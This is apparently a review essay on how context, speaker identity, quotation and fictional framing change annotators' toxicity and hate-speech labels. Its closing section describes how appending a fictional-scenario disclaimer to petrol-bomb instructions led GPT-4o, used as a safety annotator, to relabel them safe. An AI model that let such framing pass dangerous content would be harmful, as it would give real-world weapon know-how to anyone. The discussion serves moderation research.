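The annotators' comments show that they filled gaps with their own explanations. They inferred what was happening to an animal on a road and assumed that unidentified flags were American. One annotator thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain", though the researchers considered the distortion a flaw in the image. Another called an image with a different distorted face "not harmful at all".

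Twenty-eight annotators marked an image generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent. Some had clearly read the prompt. One wrote, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains". This annotator had the context but judged the image as it would look to someone without it. So giving annotators more information doesn't determine whose reaction they will judge, unless the instructions also specify this.

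Annotators scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it, and again for how harmful others would find it, but the question didn't say who the others were. On average, every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, by 0.34 points among White annotators and 0.14 among Black annotators. Annotators may have pictured different people, or pictured the same people and expected different reactions.

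Wang and colleagues provide good evidence that annotators invent missing context, but they don't show how many labels this changes or in which direction. They didn't count how often annotators did this, couldn't ask them follow-up questions, and had no group that saw the images with more background.

### When the question or the annotators change too

Annotators who see context and those who don't are sometimes answering slightly different questions. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) collected 1,500 comments that Reddit moderators had removed. Some annotators saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it responded to. The share of toxic judgments was 33.5% without the post and 37.9% with it, another apparent case of context making comments look worse.

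However, the second group had to say whether the whole sample was toxic, including the title and image, and then mark which parts were responsible. In 15.7% of their toxic judgments, they marked only the title or image, and in 81.2% they marked the comment, with or without the rest. Multiplying 37.9% by 81.2% gives about 31%. By that count, annotators judged comments toxic slightly less often in context, and the reported rise came from toxic titles and images.

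The Wikipedia experiment had a milder version of this problem. Only the in-context group had to answer an extra question about the parent's toxicity, which may have primed those annotators to look for toxicity. Nobody has tested whether it did, but only nine labels went up and four went down, so a small effect would have been enough to produce the difference.

The direction of the effect can also depend on who the annotators are. Madhyastha and colleagues gave 500 of their comments to separate groups of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning annotators. With context, the share of comments that the majority called toxic rose from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning annotators and from 23.4% to 31.0% among centrists, but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% among right-leaning annotators. With the same comments and instructions, a team that had recruited mainly right-leaning annotators would have reported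 that context makes comments look better.

### How much of the shift is chance?

Chance can also make context seem to shift judgments in one direction when the two panels differ in size. Xenos and colleagues report that about ten people scored each news comment in isolation and five scored it in context. Suppose the parent comment makes no difference, and every annotator has a 5% chance of calling any comment toxic.

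All ten isolated annotators will then say "not toxic" with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. All five in-context annotators will do so with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774. A comment's score falls if the share of toxic votes is lower in context than in isolation. This nearly always means that at least one of the ten voted toxic and none of the five did:

(1 − 0.599) × 0.774 = 0.31

Rarer combinations, such as three votes out of ten against one out of five, add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the score falls. The score stays the same if neither panel has a toxic vote (46.3% of cases) or if the shares match, as with two out of ten and one out of five (1.5%). In the remaining 21%, the score rises. Falls outnumber rises by three to two, even though context has no effect, because a larger panel has more chances to include a stray toxic vote.

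For the many comments that had only four isolated annotators, however, the imbalance disappears:

| Comparison | Same score | Lower in context | Higher in context | Falls per rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, ten annotators against five | 48% | 31% | 21% | 1.5 |
| Chance alone, four annotators against five | 63% | 18% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Observed by Xenos and colleagues | 66% | 24% | 10% | 2.5 |

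The 5% is arbitrary, but chance doesn't explain the result at other rates either. If toxic votes are rarer, the ratio for ten annotators against five rises, but it can't exceed two, because ten people cast at most twice as many stray votes as five. The observed ratio is 2.5, so the in-context annotators did judge the comments less harshly, but the count of falls and rises is a poor measure of how much.

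The drop in final labels, from 7.2% toxic to 1.2%, has a similar flaw. A comment was labeled toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, so a panel of four needed two votes and a panel of five needed three. If each annotator had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, a panel of four would label it toxic 18% of the time, and a panel of five 6% of the time. Part of the sixfold drop could therefore come from the difference in panel size.

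A better test would compare the average score of all 10,000 comments in isolation with their average score in context. A small panel gives a noisier score than a large one, but not a lower score on average, so the two averages should be nearly equal if context had no effect. In the 5% example with ten and five annotators, the averages would rarely differ by chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A larger gap would indicate a real difference between the panels, but it wouldn't prove that the parent comment caused it. Showing that would require the same pool of annotators to score the comments with and without context.

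On Twitter, Menini and colleagues did use the same pool of annotators in both conditions, with three per tweet in each. Chance alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so it can't plausibly explain 871 falls against 199 rises. The fall on Twitter is therefore much better established than the rise in the small Wikipedia experiment, though it applies only to a sample in which annotators without context had flagged nearly one tweet in five.

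## Are labels given in context better labels?

Researchers who show annotators the conversation usually assume that this produces better labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested all their classifiers against in-context labels because they assumed these were more reliable, and they called isolated labels "wrong" where the two differed. The assumption is plausible, since context can show that "Keep the hell out" is the title of a film. But a whole thread takes more effort to read, and a heated argument can make an innocent reply look bad. In 2022, Ljubešić and colleagues wrote that they knew of no one who had measured whether context improves label quality, and they designed their YouTube experiment to measure it.

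### The YouTube experiment

The 10,759 comments came from 100 discussion threads under videos about COVID-19. The ten annotators had each labelled about 50,000 comments in earlier projects. They sorted the comments into four classes: acceptable, inappropriate (obscene or vulgar), offensive, and violent (inciting physical violence). Two annotators labelled each comment in its thread, and two others labelled it without the thread.

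Ljubešić and colleagues measured label quality by agreement between annotators. For each annotator, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha with the other nine, once with context and once without. Their version of alpha treats a disagreement between "acceptable" and "violent" as worse than one between neighbouring classes. With context, alpha rose by 0.035 on average, increasing for eight of the ten annotators and falling slightly for the other two. If context made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014).

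That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the test treats the ten results as independent even though every disagreement between two annotators lowers the alpha of both. The gain is also small compared with the differences between annotators. The annotator who agreed most with the others scored about 0.2 higher than the one who agreed least.

Some of the gain may come from how alpha is calculated. Annotators chose a class other than "acceptable" 25.9% of the time without context and 28.4% of the time with it. As violations become more common, the disagreement expected by chance goes up, so the same amount of actual disagreement gives a higher alpha. With only two classes, the expected disagreement would be 2 × 0.259 × 0.741 = 0.384 without context and 2 × 0.284 × 0.716 = 0.407 with it. If alpha was 0.60 without context, it would rise to 0.62 even if annotators disagreed about as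 many comments as before. The real calculation used four ordered classes, so this is only a rough guide, but the effect could account for more than half of the gain.

Context seemed to help more with replies than with the comments that open a discussion. Agreement on replies rose for eight of the ten annotators (p = 0.014), and agreement on opening comments rose for seven (p = 0.084). Replies depend more on what came before, so this pattern would fit if the thread gives annotators information they need, but the two counts differ by only one annotator. Annotators also agreed less on replies than on opening comments, both with and without context, although replies were longer on average.

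The biggest relative change was in the violent class. The team compared each in-context label with each isolated label for the same comment. Every comment has two labels in each condition, so it contributes four pairs. In 62 pairs, the comment was labelled violent in context and acceptable alone, while in 23 it was the other way round. Both labels were "violent" in only 52 pairs. The comment about disinfecting a room with a bomb accounts for four of the 62, and as few as 16 such comments could have produced them all.

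The comment "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" looked worse in context. It appeared in an aggressive thread on a right-wing populist channel, under a video about job losses. Both annotators who saw the thread labelled the comment violent. Of the two who saw it alone, one labelled it violent and the other acceptable. Context had the opposite effect on "Drink disinfectant….the President swears by it!", which was posted under a report that a member of the US vice president's staff had caught the virus. Both annotators who saw it there labelled it acceptable, but one of those who saw it alone thought it might encourage self-harm.

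The second example is a fairly clear improvement, since the video makes the sarcasm easier to recognise. The first is harder to judge. Agreement went up, but that may be because the thread showed annotators what the writer meant by taking the country back, or because they blamed the writer for other people's comments.

### Chat, video and inside knowledge

Messages on live-streaming sites are short and scroll past quickly, so context ought to matter even more there. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 4,583 messages from Twitch, a site where people mostly stream video games. Channel moderators had already acted on every message, for example by banning the user. Three annotators, who each spent at least ten hours a week on streaming sites, identified which of 15 kinds of rule each message had broken. They judged first from the message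 alone, then with up to two minutes of earlier chat, and finally with the video for the same period.

| What annotators saw | All three named exactly the same rules | All three shared at least one rule | Final label was "non-identifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 39.7% | 54.1% | 32.9% |
| Message and chat | 41.1% | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Message, chat and video | 40.7% | 75.2% | 7.5% |

Seeing the chat made a large difference to agreement on the looser measure but almost none on the stricter one. Annotators could name several rules for one message, and they may have named more when they saw the chat. Longer lists are more likely to overlap but less likely to match exactly. Adding the video made very little difference.

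The chat clearly gave annotators some facts they had lacked. When they judged harassment from the message alone, the majority could not identify its target in 58% of cases, compared with 1% when they also had the chat. This is better evidence than the agreement figures because it shows what the annotators learned.

Annotators in Moon and colleagues' study also reported needing knowledge from outside the stream for 296 messages, or 6.6%. One streamer, for instance, had told moderators to ban anyone who typed "Gamba", which is slang for gambling. An annotator who hadn't heard of that order would have no reason to report that it mattered, so the true share is probably higher. The team did not measure how the extra knowledge affected agreement.

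The researchers chose only messages that a moderator had acted on, and the annotators knew this. They were therefore looking for a reason, and seeing the chat gave them more places to find one. Some of the reasons they agreed on may not have been the moderator's. The researchers list "I'm 11 so I'm really sad" as a ban with no apparent reason, but Twitch doesn't allow users under 13, which may well be why the moderator banned the writer.

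### When agreement falls or stays the same

Madhyastha and colleagues found that agreement fell when annotators saw the Reddit post that a comment replied to. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, fell from 0.36 to 0.20, from 0.22 to 0.10, and from 0.11 to 0.09 in the three batches of 500 comments. Raw agreement fell by five to eight percentage points.

This is the strongest direct evidence against the YouTube result, but the fall in agreement doesn't show that context made annotators less consistent about the comments themselves. The annotators with context also had to judge the post's title and image, and two people who agree about a comment may still disagree about the image. Different people also labelled the two conditions.

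On Wikipedia texts, Pavlopoulos and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, based on only 123 texts. Annotators labelled about 1% of the larger Wikipedia sample toxic, so if these texts were typical, only one or two of them were toxic. Both figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether context helped.

Annotators may also not read the context they are given, as happened with longer threads in the early Wikipedia trials. Their labels are then isolated labels, even though the dataset describes them as in-context. An experiment with such annotators would find few flips and no change in agreement, and researchers might conclude that context is unimportant. The YouTube annotators were trained students who worked through whole discussions, which may be one reason context helped them. Madhyastha and colleagues, by contrast, paid crowdworkers three cents to judge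 a comment alone and six cents to judge it with its post.

Even trained annotators with full threads often disagree. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments. Two annotators, each with four weeks of training, labelled every entry after reading everything before it in the thread. Their kappa was 0.583, which is moderate but better than in many abuse datasets. There were no isolated labels for comparison, so we can't tell whether context raised or lowered agreement.

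Agreement was highest, at 0.754, for slurs used without hate, which annotators had to recognise from the entry alone, and lowest, at 0.267, for counter speech, which they could recognise only from earlier messages. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that annotators had little practice with counter speech because it was rare, and that it is often unclear whether a reply challenges abuse or supports it. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the final dataset has 220 labels for counter speech and only 149 for non-hateful slurs. The team adds that an annotator who misses abuse early in a thread will also misread the later replies that depend on it.

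Agreement figures from different studies can also be misleading when researchers use different formulas. Menini and colleagues report a kappa of 0.713 for their in-context labels, compared with 0.583 for Reddit, but their formula assumes that two annotators agree by chance half the time. Chance agreement was much higher, since annotators called only 10% of the tweets abusive. Their counts and raw agreement of 85.6% imply that Krippendorff's alpha would have been between 0.23 and 0.49.

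### None, some or all of the conversation

Most of these experiments compare context with no context. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) also tests partial context, to find out how much of a conversation crowdworkers need when they rate a system that recommends films. The study used responses from 40 conversations, which people had written while playing the part of the system. Annotators saw none, some or all of the earlier messages. Three annotators judged whether each response was relevant to the user's request, and three rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. Those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message.

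| Earlier messages shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Annotators agreed more on relevance when they saw more context, but they agreed most on usefulness when they saw only part of the conversation. Siro and colleagues suggest that the full conversation sometimes gave annotators conflicting evidence. For example, a response might recommend a film the user had already seen, and the user might then say they would watch it. With so few responses, the drop in agreement on usefulness from 0.68 to 0.56 could also be chance. Overload seems an unlikely explanation, because a whole conversation had only ten or eleven messages of about 14 words each.

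Annotators without context rated recommendations more favourably. When they couldn't see what the user had asked for, they had no grounds for marking a recommendation down, so they tended to assume it was fine.

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong, as the usefulness ratings show. Those who saw no earlier messages agreed with one another reasonably well, and so did those who saw all of them. But the two groups gave the same rating to only 15% of the responses, whereas random ratings spread evenly over the three points would have matched on about a third. For most responses, at least one group must have been wrong about how useful the response was, and we can't tell which from the kappas.

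### Why agreement is a poor measure of quality

A calculation shows why the YouTube result can't settle whether context improves labels. Suppose that half of a set of replies are toxic, and that annotators can't tell which without context, so they guess. Two annotators will agree half the time, and alpha will be 0. Now suppose that the conversation makes the meaning clearer, and each annotator gets 90% of the replies right. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and alpha will be

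1 − 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.64

Next, suppose annotators are swayed only by the mood of the thread. They call 90% of the replies in angry threads toxic and 90% of those in calm threads harmless. Half the threads are angry, but in this example mood is unrelated to whether a reply is toxic. Annotators still agree 82% of the time, with an alpha of 0.64, but only half of their labels are right. A researcher could not distinguish this case from the previous one using the agreement figures alone.

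Context can also improve labels while lowering agreement. Suppose a set of 100 tweets has 30 with friendly swearing, 10 with abusive swearing, and 60 that are harmless and contain no swearing. Annotators who see only the tweets flag every one that contains swearing. They agree perfectly, so alpha is 1, but they label only 70 tweets correctly. When they also see the conversation, each annotator judges 80% of the swearing tweets correctly and still gets the other 60 right. Accuracy rises to 92%, but alpha falls to 0.47 because annotators make their mistakes on different tweets.

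The second situation is plausible. In Menini and colleagues' experiment, isolated labels followed swear words much more closely than in-context labels did, and a list of swear words is easy to apply consistently. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024) give a small example in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*. The three authors marked inappropriate words in 209 Reddit comments. Two of them marked such words regardless of context, as their guidelines required, and agreed at a kappa of 0.805. The third considered whether the writer meant to offend someone, and agreed with the other two at only 0.587 and 0.573.

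Part of that gap is unrelated to context, because the third annotator also marked longer phrases, such as "shit comments" where the others marked just "shit". But Barbarestani and colleagues then settled disagreements by majority vote under the strict rule. That made sense for a study of inappropriate words, but in a study of abuse it would have outvoted the only annotator who had considered whether the writer meant to be abusive.

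Majority votes can produce wrong labels even when annotators see the full context. Vidgen and colleagues had an expert lead a discussion of every disagreement, partly because they did not trust a majority to get difficult cases right. They give the example of "orange man bad", a phrase that looks like an attack on Donald Trump but mocks his critics. Two annotators who didn't know the joke could read the whole thread and agree on the wrong label. The team says such nuances became apparent only after several reviews and group discussion. The kappa of 0.583 doesn't measure the labels that resulted from this process.

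Ljubešić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is far from a full measure of quality, but still conclude that nobody should label hate speech outside its conversation. A better argument for this is that some definitions, such as that of counter-hate, depend on the earlier comment, and would do so even if agreement fell. The in-context label is very likely better when the context gives annotators a fact that the definition requires, but the case for it is much weaker when the context only changes their impression of the writer, as it may have done with "Take your country back".

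### What labels could be checked against

A stronger test would compare both sets of labels with something other than the annotators' own agreement. If the definition of hate requires an intention to vilify, it makes sense to ask the writer. Writers may lie, especially if the truth would get them banned, but they could clear up many cases of sarcasm and quotation. Toxicity is usually defined by its likely effect on other people in the discussion, so it makes more sense to ask the person who received the comment, or to check whether they left the discussion.

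*You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) compared the perspectives of people involved in suspected cyberbullying with those of outside annotators. Models based on the insiders' perspectives found a larger share of the bullying posts. This supports asking the people affected, but that differs from showing outsiders more of the conversation, because an outsider can read every message and still not know why a nickname hurts.

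A moderator's decision is the natural standard for judging whether a comment breaks a platform's rules. Madhyastha and colleagues had annotators label comments that Reddit moderators had removed, and the majority vote was "toxic" for only about 30% of them. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong about the rest, because moderators also remove comments for other reasons, such as talking about politics on a football forum. To check labels against removals, researchers would need to know which rule the moderator applied and include comments that moderators had left up.

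None of the experiments that compared isolated and in-context labels checked them against the views of the writer or recipient, or against a moderator's stated reason. Siro and colleagues say that without ratings from the actual users, they can't claim to know the best way to show annotators the conversation. For toxicity, the closest check is a later review of Menini and colleagues' tweets, in which one researcher found fewer mistakes among the in-context labels. But that researcher had also read the conversations, so a hostile thread could have misled the researcher in the same way as the annotators.

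## What changes when annotators know the speaker, the purpose or the fictional frame?

Some context lies outside the conversation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is a warning sign of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. An annotator can't tell these cases apart without knowing who sent the message and why. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset that contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. Most research on speakers and purposes concerns dialect, slurs and quotation.

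### Telling annotators who wrote a tweet

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and conventions about swearing. In it, "I saw his ass yesterday" means much the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar tendency in human labels. In two widely used collections of tweets, annotators were more likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if its vocabulary resembled African American English, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. Menini and colleagues later relabelled the second collection with conversations as context.

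These correlations don't show that annotators misjudged anything, because the tweets may also have differed in what they said. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet. Another also read that software had identified its dialect as African American English, and the third read that its author was probably Black. Each group gave five ratings per tweet. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, they answered as follows:

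| What workers knew | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to me: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether the tweets could offend anyone, but only the author's race significantly lowered their ratings of how offensive they personally found the tweets.

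The first result is odd if one takes the question literally, because some readers might still object to a swear word even when the worker knows that the author is Black. Workers were apparently answering a narrower question, such as whether somebody could reasonably take offence.

Both informed groups received a rule for judging the tweets as well as information about who wrote them. Their instructions explained that certain words are harmless in African American English. The version about race also included worked examples, one of which marked a Black author's tweet containing the n-word as not toxic. A fourth group with the rule but no information about individual authors would have helped to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of knowing the speaker.

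Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Their results also cover only tweets in African American English, so the workers who knew the author's race might have become more lenient towards everyone. There were only 81 of these workers, each rating about 83 tweets on average, so a few unusually lenient people could have affected the result. The simple t-test in the paper doesn't obviously allow for that.

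Still, part of the change is very likely an improvement. A worker who learns that "his ass" can simply mean "him" understands the sentence better. If the tweet is a plain insult, the author's race is less informative and might lead a worker to wrongly excuse the insult.

Recruiting Black annotators, who are more likely to know the dialect, may not solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they rated tweets in African American English. Political views mattered more in another part of that study, where conservative annotators rated such posts as more offensive.

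### Reclaimed slurs

Knowing the speaker should matter most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have taken over from the people who insulted them. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) studies these slurs in tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. The researchers chose 109 tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that a classifier had scored as highly toxic. They then made several versions of each by swapping in eight slurs aimed at gay, lesbian or transgender people.

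Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting posts, two to each post. They judged each post first as if its author belonged to the group that the slur names (an in-group author), and then as if the author did not (an out-group author). They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author.

The same people judged the same words, so this gap can't come from a difference between two panels. Much of it comes from the definition of harm the team gave them. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to out-group authors. The other two, causing a reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everybody. Someone who followed this definition strictly would have judged most insults from in-group authors harmless. The annotators seem to have been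 stricter than that, since the in-group posts they called harmful were mostly ones in which the author used the slur against someone else.

Annotators didn't always label posts by out-group authors as harmful. They were more forgiving when the author was recalling an incident, quoting someone, objecting to a slur or discussing the word itself, and they were also less sure about these posts. They agreed less about out-group authors in general (kappa of 0.60) than about in-group authors (0.80).

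Many of the posts are hard to imagine coming from an outsider. For more than half of them, both annotators thought the text clearly implied an in-group author. In one, the writer says that not all members of the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". An annotator who judges it as an outsider's post has to imagine someone pretending to belong to the group.

Some evidence suggests that people in general take the author's group into account. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, 1,854 people provided judgments for a study of simulated posts that varied the slur and the author's demographics. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o agreed with human judgments particularly well on norms that allow marginalised groups to use reclaimed slurs.

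But members of a group may disagree about what those norms are. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 300 posts, a hundred each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and the b-word. Every annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur in the posts they labelled. They answered several questions about each post, including whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author was in-group, and if the author was out-group. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

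| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators did not agree even when they were told the author's group. They agreed more on whether the use was derogatory, even though they had to answer that question without assuming anything about the author. The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may be misleading, because alpha can be that low even if nearly all annotators want to report outsiders who use the word.

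Some of the disagreement was about what the posts meant. One person thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts used the f-word in the British sense of a cigarette, and at least one used the b-word for a dog. An annotator who saw repeated lines that might have been about women of colour said "this could be nothing or hate speech". More context could settle many of these cases.

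Assuming that an author is "in-group" would not settle every case, because it leaves open which group counts and whether that group has reclaimed the word. In interviews, one trans participant said that the f-word belonged to gay men who aren't trans, which made the participant an outsider to it. Other participants described differences between generations and between countries.

Dorn and colleagues got much higher agreement from annotators who also belonged to the communities concerned, probably largely because their definition specified how much the speaker's identity should count. The posts also differed. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that seemed free of contempt, while Chance and colleagues mixed tweets with examples from hate-speech datasets.

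Low agreement among annotators also makes it harder to test AI systems on such posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran eight systems on the same 300 posts and found that none reliably matched the community's judgment. The systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. But when annotators judged whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, their alpha was −0.025, meaning they agreed no more than chance would predict. It is therefore difficult to say which answers the systems should have given.

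### One sentence in two situations

The speaker and the setting can also change how people take a compliment. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "your English is very good", which is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student but may imply that the speaker expected worse when a white man says it to a non-white colleague.

The team took 1,000 statements from a website where people report everyday slights of this kind. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write an offensive and a harmless context, each consisting of a situation, a speaker and a listener. This worked for 982 statements. Three annotators then rated each statement in both contexts and chose the context that made it more offensive. For example, "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" was harmless from a caller on the phone and offensive from a male manager to a female subordinate in a meeting.

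For their tests of AI models, Zhou and colleagues kept only 344 combinations of statement and context on which all three annotators agreed. Half were offensive and half harmless, which suggests that 172 statements, or 18% of the original 982, were kept with both of their contexts. That share is small given that GPT-3.5 wrote the contexts specifically to reverse the judgment, but a single dissenting rating was enough to exclude a combination.

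Any label an annotator gives "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" without context will be right for one of the two situations and wrong for the other, so isolated labels on this set are exactly 50% accurate. Context can therefore completely determine the correct label, but the result doesn't show how often it does, because the team selected statements that could be judged either way.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at which settings made statements sound worse. Workplaces made up 28% of the more offensive contexts and 6% of the less offensive ones, while families made up 3% and 11%. The researchers link this to earlier findings that people tolerate rude language more among those they know well. That may be true, but GPT-3.5 generated the settings. If it tends to place offensive scenes in offices, the figures would look similar even if annotators cared only about who was speaking to whom.

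### Quoting hate in order to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, and "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. People who argue against hate often have to mention hateful claims. Someone who writes "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" is mentioning a hateful claim to reject it.

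Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that annotation forms often don't distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. A typical question is whether a text contains hateful or disrespectful language. A rebuttal that quotes such language contains it, so an annotator who takes the question literally will flag the rebuttal.

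Many mentions are also hard to recognise in isolation because people writing online often leave out quotation marks. One reply in the study reads, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" Readers need to see the comment it answers to know that the phrase comes from a complaint about children learning about Islam at school. Annotators in the Reddit experiment had the same difficulty recognising counter-hate when they couldn't see the parent comment.

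Gligorić and colleagues tested several automated systems on hateful statements and on rebuttals that human experts had written to them.

| System | Rebuttals flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective API, identity-attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective API, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
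| ToxiGen classifier | 24.4% | 77.8% |

The insult score flagged the fewest rebuttals, but mainly because it flagged little of anything. GPT-4 had the best overall record, though its error rate varied with the group under discussion. It flagged 12% of the rebuttals to hate against Jews and only 1% of those to hate against women, which suggests that certain topics made it more likely to flag a text regardless of what the writer was saying about them.

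GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the rebuttals with quotation marks and 7% of those without, even though quotation marks show that the words are someone else's. The percentages imply that there were about 90 rebuttals, only seven of them with quotation marks, so the comparison is between two errors in seven and six in 83. The same pattern appeared with rebuttals to misinformation (25% against 10%), where it was statistically significant. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to quote harsher language word for word.

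With a definition of use and mention, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 flagged only 1.6% of the rebuttals. The share of real hate it caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%.

These figures don't show how often human annotators make the mistake, because the team didn't ask any to rate the texts. It counted every rebuttal as harmless by definition. Systems like Perspective may have learned the error from annotators who flagged quoted hate, or the training data may have contained too few quotations for the systems to learn how to handle them.

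A mention isn't always harmless, either. Some readers object to certain slurs even in quotation, especially when the writer could easily have avoided spelling them out. A writer can also attribute a hateful claim to someone else just to spread it. Distinguishing use from mention establishes whether the writer is asserting the claim, but an annotator may need to decide more than that.

### What fiction changes

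Novelists also write hateful or violent sentences that they don't assert. An annotator who sees a threat from a novel without the title or the surrounding chapter might easily take it for a real one. But none of the experiments on conversations presented the same passage as fiction to one group and as an ordinary message to another, so they don't measure how many labels would change.

The nearest evidence comes from research on imaginative resistance in experimental philosophy. Readers accept dragons and time travel, but they often reject a story's claim that a cruel act was right, even within its fictional world. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada reported in 2014 that genre affects this resistance. A reader might accept that a human sacrifice is right in the world of a myth but reject the same idea in a detective story.

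If annotators respond the same way, a passage could get different moral judgments depending on the kind of book they think it comes from. The effect on a toxicity label is much less certain, because readers can accept that the gods really did demand a sacrifice without deciding whether the text is offensive or whether a website should publish it.

A single label for a work of fiction can answer at least three different questions. One is whether the act is wrong within the story. Another is whether the author endorses it. The last is whether the text does harm in the real world, for example by teaching a dangerous skill or encouraging attacks on a minority. The answers can come apart, as in these invented cases:

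| Text | Is the act wrong in the story? | Does the author endorse it? | Does the text do harm in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime novel in which a murderer boasts | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A myth in which a sacrifice saves the harvest | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A novel that celebrates the massacre of a minority | No | Yes | Quite possibly |
| A thriller with a working recipe for a bomb | Yes | No | Yes |

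Genre mostly affects whether annotators think a text endorses a norm violation. They can judge endorsement only from a larger part of the work, since a sympathetic narrator may turn out to be a fool or a liar. Genre matters less when they judge danger, because a recipe for something harmful is about as dangerous in a thriller as in a manual.

Suppose three annotators label the thriller, each with a different question in mind. One calls it a violation because the bombing is wrong. Another passes it because the author plainly disapproves. The third calls it a violation because the recipe works. The majority label is "violation", by two votes to one. The novel about the massacre could get the same label by the same margin, if the annotators judging endorsement and harm call it a violation and the other passes it because the story treats the killing as right. A developer who sees only the labels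 can't tell that cutting a page could fix the thriller but not the novel about the massacre.

Annotators sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when the task is simpler than judging fiction. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 conversations between users and a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's response was safe. Some consistently marked responses unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. With fiction, an annotator has to separate the character, the author and the effect on readers, which is probably harder. A form that asked about each separately would at least show which one each answer was about.

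### When the frame is a pretext

One objection to taking these frames into account is that anyone can falsely claim one. A writer can easily add "this is a fictional scenario" to a dangerous text, pretend to belong to a group, or present their own opinion as a quotation. If annotators accept such claims, people who want harmful text to pass will learn to make them.

Oesterling and colleagues found an example while testing a way to predict how annotators label AI answers. They trained simple models to predict an annotator's labels from the topics in a text, such as weapons or drugs. They then had GPT-4o edit answers that the annotator had labelled unsafe, changing only enough that the simple model should predict "safe". If the annotator's own label also changed, that was evidence that the simple model had identified what the annotator's labels depended on. The annotators in this test were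 language models.

Some of the edits substantially changed the content, as when one turned instructions for posting a bomb into instructions for posting a gift. But GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb unchanged and only added a note at the end saying that the text was fictional and that readers should not try it, should put safety first and should obey the law. Oesterling and colleagues list this as a failure of the editing because the dangerous content remained. GPT-4o, which was also the annotator, still changed its label from unsafe to safe.

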